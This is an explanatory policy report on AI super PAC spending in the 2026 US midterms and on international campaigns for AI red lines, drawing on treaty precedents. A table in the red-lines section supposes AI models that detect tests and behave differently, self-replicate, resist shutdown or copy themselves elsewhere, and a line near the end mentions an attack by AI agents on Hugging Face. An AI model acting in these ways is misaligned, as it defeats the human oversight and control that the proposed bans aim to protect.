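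Campaigns have diverged by party faster than voters have. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) searched broadcast captions and online ad libraries from July to October for phrases such as "Big Tech" and "data center", and found them in ads from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. The group advocates for Democrats to keep using this message. Most of the ads were about electricity bills or corruption, but viewers could still conclude from them that restraining AI companies is a Democratic cause, and the partisan divide over climate may have begun this way.

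### Divisions within the parties

Among Republicans, populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley distrust AI companies, while the technology investors close to the White House want few rules. The Nation (2026) reports that Innovation Council Action, a non-profit aligned with Trump's deregulatory agenda, pledged $100 million for the midterms. The populists can win despite such spending. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI money and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

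Democrats disagree about how closely to work with the industry. Some members of Congress from California opposed their own state's SB 1047, while Bernie Sanders and many union leaders treat AI executives as opponents. The two wings competed for a Los Angeles seat in November, when the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres defeated Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat with industry backing. His defeat is weak evidence about the politics of AI because he had also faced misconduct allegations (Rynning, 2026, *Newcomer Gonzales-Torres defeats incumbent in California's 34th Congressional District race*).

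### Who paid for the campaigns

AI developers and a few of their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related non-profits by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money from both sides of the argument over regulation.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Axios reports in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April. Brockman later abandoned a second gift of $25 million. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely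 (2026) attributes his decision to pressure from OpenAI's staff.

The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has ties to Americans for Responsible Innovation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic has barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a restricted gift can free a group's other money for campaigns. The non-profit sent nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in one reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

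Guardrails Alliance is much smaller. Democratic organisers founded it with support from technology workers, and it campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules. In October it announced $1.2 million in ads against Gomez and two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, all of whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

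Guardrails Alliance wanted voters to think about AI, but *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that the two big networks' ads largely avoided the subject. Candidates who win with the help of such ads know who paid for them but have no particular mandate on AI.

### The Bores primary

The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act on frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts total spending for Bores by safety super PACs at $19 million.

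Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had spent heavily to defeat Bores, but Lasher also supports AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause on data centers. He told both companies' allies that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you".

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be true, but the backlash coincided with millions of dollars in favourable advertising, and their effects are hard to separate. Lasher was also the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

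### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to Stan. After the New York primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

The table gives results from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. All the candidates named are Republicans.

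| Race | Who spent | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham | $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count | Graham lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost |
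| The same race | Guardrails Alliance, against Buckhout | $612,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, for Rhett Marques in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts in the primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers | Just over $1 million | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins | $810,000 | Collins lost |

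Michigan's result is awkward for a broad coalition because two groups that both want safeguards on AI backed opposite parties. Guardrails Alliance had backed the winner, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence, while the Alliance for a Better Future paid to elect his opponent. In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future bought an ad for a Republican senator, warning that politicians like Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI "for their benefit". The ad gives conservatives a reason to distrust laws that the alliance may later ask them to support.

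Collins had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the 2025 moratorium. Her defeat gave Democrats a seat, but AI safety advocates lost a Republican who had helped them.

### Did the money change any outcome?

Super PACs often advertise their win rates, but a group that mostly backs incumbents will win most of its races even if its ads do nothing. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries by the summer and two were still awaiting theirs, while Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's.

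*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much backing favourites can raise a group's success rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and could still claim a success rate of about 92%.

The losses are no better as evidence, because most of the AI groups' losing candidates in November were Republicans in a year when Democrats won both chambers. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits some Democratic victories to anger over data centers, but a Republican with no AI money would have struggled too. In June, before that anger peaked, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters.

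Experiments suggest that general-election ads may not matter much. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had, on average, almost no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Primaries leave more room for persuasion because voters can't rely on party labels. The networks' decision to spend $50.7 million on primaries therefore makes sense, though $21.3 million of it went to the fight over Bores.

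The money may influence politicians more than voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks partly want to show other politicians what happens to the industry's critics and friends. If a legislator quietly dropped a bill out of fear, election results wouldn't show it. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether members became less likely to sponsor AI bills after colleagues in neighbouring districts faced an AI super PAC.

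### Does safety money provoke counter-spending?

Leicht argues that when safety money flows through a few visible groups, opponents spend against it, and that they can cancel its effect with much less money. The New York primary fits the second claim, since Leading the Future spent less than the other side and the candidate it opposed lost. But Lasher's head start could explain that result even if Leading the Future's spending had no effect.

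The order of events fits less well. Public First started months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. According to Calvin, Leading the Future also acted first against Bores, so the safety money was a response. Guardrails Alliance likewise chose its October targets because the industry had backed them. But Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's work on state laws, so safety advocates may have provoked the industry through lobbying rather than campaign money.

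The safety and industry networks opposed each other in only one of the first 35 or so elections in which AI groups spent money, the one in New York. If safety money regularly drew industry money, this should have happened often. The evidence therefore supports a different version of Leicht's claim, that conspicuous AI money of any kind attracts opponents. Dated spending records for each race would show more precisely which network spent first.

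Leicht also worries that these fights scare candidates away from AI altogether. The advertising count suggests that by October many candidates were willing to attack Big Tech and data centers, but that isn't the same as taking a position on frontier models.

### Staying bipartisan

Leicht's remedy is to fund many separate messengers, so that a Republican hawk, a pro-technology moderate and a left-wing populist can each hear the case for AI safety from someone they trust. Both big networks already have one arm for each party. But Public First's Republican arm, Defending Our Values, had less than $315,000 on hand at midyear. A Republican arm that depends on the same donors as the Democratic one also may not seem very separate.

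When Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce a bill together, supporters of each party see someone from their own side backing it, and neither party can easily call it the other's project. The Pro-Human AI Declaration's signers from the left and right have a similar effect, though signing carries much less political risk for a politician than voting. Paired sponsors can also split, as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan might if she insists on letting states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

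Advocates can also keep politically charged causes out of safety bills. Campbell and Kay's experiment suggests that Republicans will take the danger more seriously if the proposed remedy is a test or legal liability than if it is public ownership of AI companies. But advocates would then be leaving out the demands of unions and the left, who matter a great deal to the party that will control Congress.

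### The case for letting one party lead

Some advocates, according to Leicht, who does not share their view, think bipartisanship is desirable but unnecessary. They argue that Democrats will drive technology regulation whatever safety groups do, and that no Democrat can win against labor, child-safety groups and public opinion. A party that treats an issue as its own gives it committee time and keeps returning to it after defeats.

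Climate policy is the best example. After decades of failed attempts at a bipartisan law, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, in 2022 without any Republican votes. Three years later, Republicans used their own budget bill to end or shorten many of its tax credits. Democrats had passed the act under the Senate's budget procedure, which could not be used to pass rules for testing AI models.

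Most laws don't pass on party-line votes. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee found that majority parties rarely enact their priorities over the minority's united opposition, and usually need a good deal of support from the other party.

In the Congress that meets in January 2027, Democrats will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, plus one more for every Democrat who sides with the industry. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators, as well as Republican votes in the House. The 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium is a poor guide to which Republicans would provide those votes, since most Republicans joined the opposition late.

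Democratic ownership of the issue can still achieve something before 2029. Committee chairs can summon AI executives, demand the unpublished rules for testing frontier models, and try to attach a safety provision to a defense bill that Trump wants to sign. El-Sayed and Manny Rutinel, who beat Evans in Colorado, will be in Congress to push for these steps.

The order in which Democrats bring bills to a vote could matter as much as the bills' contents. If they begin with El-Sayed's ban on superintelligence, most Republicans will probably vote against it and then have to defend that vote. Beginning with a testing bill that has a Republican co-sponsor would let some Republicans support AI safety before they vote on a ban. But Democrats who want a clear contrast for the 2028 presidential election have a reason to begin with the ban, since they can't campaign against Republicans over a bill that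 Republicans support.

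## International campaigns for AI red lines

A ban on superintelligence passed by Congress would not bind a developer in China, so some safety advocates campaign for red lines, meaning uses or behaviors of AI that governments would agree to ban everywhere. They expect rival governments to accept a short list of bans more easily than a full system of regulation, because all want to avoid disasters that cross borders.

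The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025, distinguishes what people do with AI from what AI systems do themselves. The table lists examples from the campaign and adds the main difficulty in checking each.

| Possible red line | Why it is hard to verify |
|---|---|
| No AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Nuclear powers won't show rivals their command systems, and could change the software after an inspection |
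| No weapons that kill without meaningful human control | The same drone may work with or without an operator, depending on its software |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance | The governments that would enforce the ban are often the ones doing the surveillance |
| No AI systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction | A model may refuse in a test but comply after someone removes its safeguards |
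| No self-replication or major self-improvement without human authorization | It could happen inside a company's own data center, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test |
| No systems that people can't shut down | A successful drill doesn't show that the switch would work against a model that resists or has copied itself elsewhere |

Inspectors would need access to laboratories and computer systems to check compliance with most of the proposed bans, whereas satellites can photograph missile silos. The campaign suggests an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with national regulators licensing advanced systems and punishing violations.

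### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on September 22, 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" in place, by the end of 2026. It warns about loss of control as well as engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations.

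More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They include Geoffrey Hinton, former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Kate Crawford, a scholar known for her work on the social harms of AI. Several signatories work in China, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both at Tsinghua University. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as organisations.

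The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This makes it easier to sign but postpones the hardest arguments. In its first six months the campaign held six workshops in five countries, and it reports that the same six risks came up at every one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. However, the organisers are reporting on their own events, and agreeing on a list of risks is much easier than agreeing on the wording of a ban.

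They hoped that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly would invite negotiations, or that a group of willing governments would start negotiating a treaty themselves.

### What governments have done

Governments had not agreed on red lines by early December 2026. However, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week that September, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

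The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives every country the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where they can all speak, but neither can make binding rules.

On September 21, 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for compulsory testing of models before companies deploy them. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the signatories, but the United States, China, Britain, France and India did not sign.

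The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). At a Security Council meeting on September 23, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Shang and Tan's Chinese-language report for Xinhua (2026). China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China risks little by supporting shared governance while the United States rejects it,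 so its position is hard to judge until someone proposes inspections.

Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call of November 9. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counted six governments and ten companies, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

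The signers of the Paris Call promised common methods for evaluating models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training. This promise is the closest the text comes to a red line, but it doesn't cover published copies of open models, and the declaration has no penalties or shared limits on risk. CeSIA, one of the Global Call's two organisers, said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power.

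On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Even if governments meet his deadline, the framework will come almost a year later than the Global Call wanted, and it may not ban anything. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing governments to act (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

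### How campaigners banned landmines and nuclear weapons

The Global Call cites the treaties banning antipersonnel landmines and nuclear weapons as proof that smaller countries and civil society can make binding law without the great powers.

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Survivors who had lost limbs spoke to diplomats and journalists, while doctors and mine-clearance experts documented the injuries and argued that the weapon's military value didn't justify them. Governments first discussed mines under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, but in 1996 those talks produced only restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria, Norway, South Africa and other countries that supported a ban helped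 lead the negotiations, which took place outside the UN's usual forums. They refused the exceptions that the United States wanted, including one for Korea.

In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, and just over 160 now belong to it. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Campaigners then used the treaty to stigmatise mines by publicising their use and embarrassing the countries and companies that still made them.

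The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, followed a similar plan. Unlike the American freeze campaign of the 1980s, it wanted a complete ban and didn't wait for the superpowers. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, doctors and the Red Cross described what nuclear weapons do to people. Supporters then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. By late 2025, 95 had signed it and 74 were full parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined.

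### The slower campaign against autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on November 21 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a treaty, and the campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to one, but all 128 parties had to agree. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient.

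The conference instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text. Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
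|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign began | 1992 | 2007 | 2013 |
| Forum | Talks outside the UN, led by sympathetic states | UN General Assembly, by majority vote | CCW, by consensus |
| Result | Treaty in 1997 | Treaty in 2017 | No treaty |
| Support | Just over 160 parties | 74 parties by late 2025 | 98 states for a binding treaty or open to one |
| Major powers outside or opposed | United States, Russia, China, India | All nine nuclear-armed states | United States and Russia |

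The consensus rule explains much of the delay, but probably not all of it. Landmines were an old weapon that many armies could do without, and their victims were easy to see. But armies expect autonomous weapons to become more useful, and it is often hard to establish whether a person or a program chose the target. Supporters could leave the CCW, as the landmine campaigners did, and write a treaty with willing states. They would get a stronger text sooner, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would not be part of it.

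### Would a treaty without the great powers work for AI?

Supporters of this approach argue that the norm a treaty sets can influence countries that never sign it. The United States stayed out of the treaty banning antipersonnel mines but hardly used them in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty can't be the only reason, because Congress had already banned exports of these mines in 1992, before negotiations began.

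Smaller countries may also have more influence over AI than they had over mines. An American developer wants customers in Europe, Japan and Canada, and might follow one set of rules worldwide rather than lose those customers. The Netherlands and Japan, both signers of the Paris Call, supply machines that make advanced chips. If they sold these machines only to countries that accepted inspections, a treaty would have consequences even for countries that refused to sign. But the United States and China could retaliate, and a rule about AI sales wouldn't cover a company that crossed a red line with a model it used only internally.

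A treaty on AI red lines would be weak without the United States and China, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. A country that stops laying landmines makes its own land safer even if its neighbours keep laying them, but a pandemic made with AI or a model that escaped human control could harm people everywhere, including in countries that had complied with the treaty.

Suppose five companies build frontier models, and each has an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%. If a treaty covers only one of the companies and makes it perfectly safe, the chance falls to about 15%. If it covers all five and halves the risk from each, the chance falls to just under 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a treaty with 160 members could achieve less than a weaker agreement between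 two countries, if the weaker agreement covers more of the companies.

Fear of a rival can also weaken a norm. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A country that had respected an AI red line might similarly abandon it if a rival crossed it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model for AI. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Signatures alone would not have been enough, since the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards.

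The United States and China could start with red lines they already accept. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would mostly extend commitments both countries made in an older treaty. Neither measure would stop companies from building superintelligence, but a coalition of smaller countries could keep asking for further limits.

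### Strains within a worldwide coalition

Many poorer countries worry as much about being shut out of AI as about its dangers. The September appeal calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. Guterres made his November proposal at a summit in Barbados, where participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to help countries share regional pools of AI chips. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

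These countries' suspicion has a precedent. The 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other parties promised not to acquire any. If governments froze AI development now, American and Chinese companies would keep their lead, and everyone else would have to buy AI from them or do without.

Safety advocates could answer part of this objection by offering something in return. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries more time to comply and later a fund to help them do so. An AI treaty could offer shared computing centers as a similar incentive, and modest regional ones would be far too small to train frontier models. But advocates who want less computing power worldwide would have to support building more of it in some places.

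The landmine campaign could put pressure on elected governments through voters and newspapers, but Chinese organisations depend on official permission and can't openly campaign against government policy. The Global Call's Chinese signers are mostly academics and heads of institutes with ties to officials. They may be able to persuade officials in private, but they can't threaten them with electoral defeat. The Chinese government does address AI safety, and published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

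If American campaigners can slow American companies but have no comparable influence in Beijing, opponents will say they are helping China, which could hurt the coalition in America too. The obvious reply is to demand that both countries stop together, but that depends on verification that doesn't yet exist.

### Team Human

Most of the Global Call's signers are experts or former officials, while the Team Human campaign uses online video creators to reach a much larger audience. Its statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and its supporters include the science channels Mark Rober (83 million subscribers) and Kurzgesagt (more than 25 million). Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes tracking advanced chips, creating an international watchdog, and reaching an agreement under which the United States, China and other major countries would slow down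 together. It also links to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

The creators have signed for different reasons. The creator of the channel Joseph's Machines cites the July attack by AI agents on Hugging Face. Lindsay Nikole wants to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. A slowdown might help with all three, but a treaty that prevented models from escaping human control could fail to reduce misinformation or electricity use.

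Team Human advertises that its participating creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them. But many people follow several of these channels, and subscribing to one doesn't mean someone will sign a petition or call a legislator. The campaign has brought publicity so far, but no government has agreed to the slowdown it wants. The Center for AI Safety planned to take the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026. It did not list Beijing, although the slowdown needs China's agreement as much as America's.
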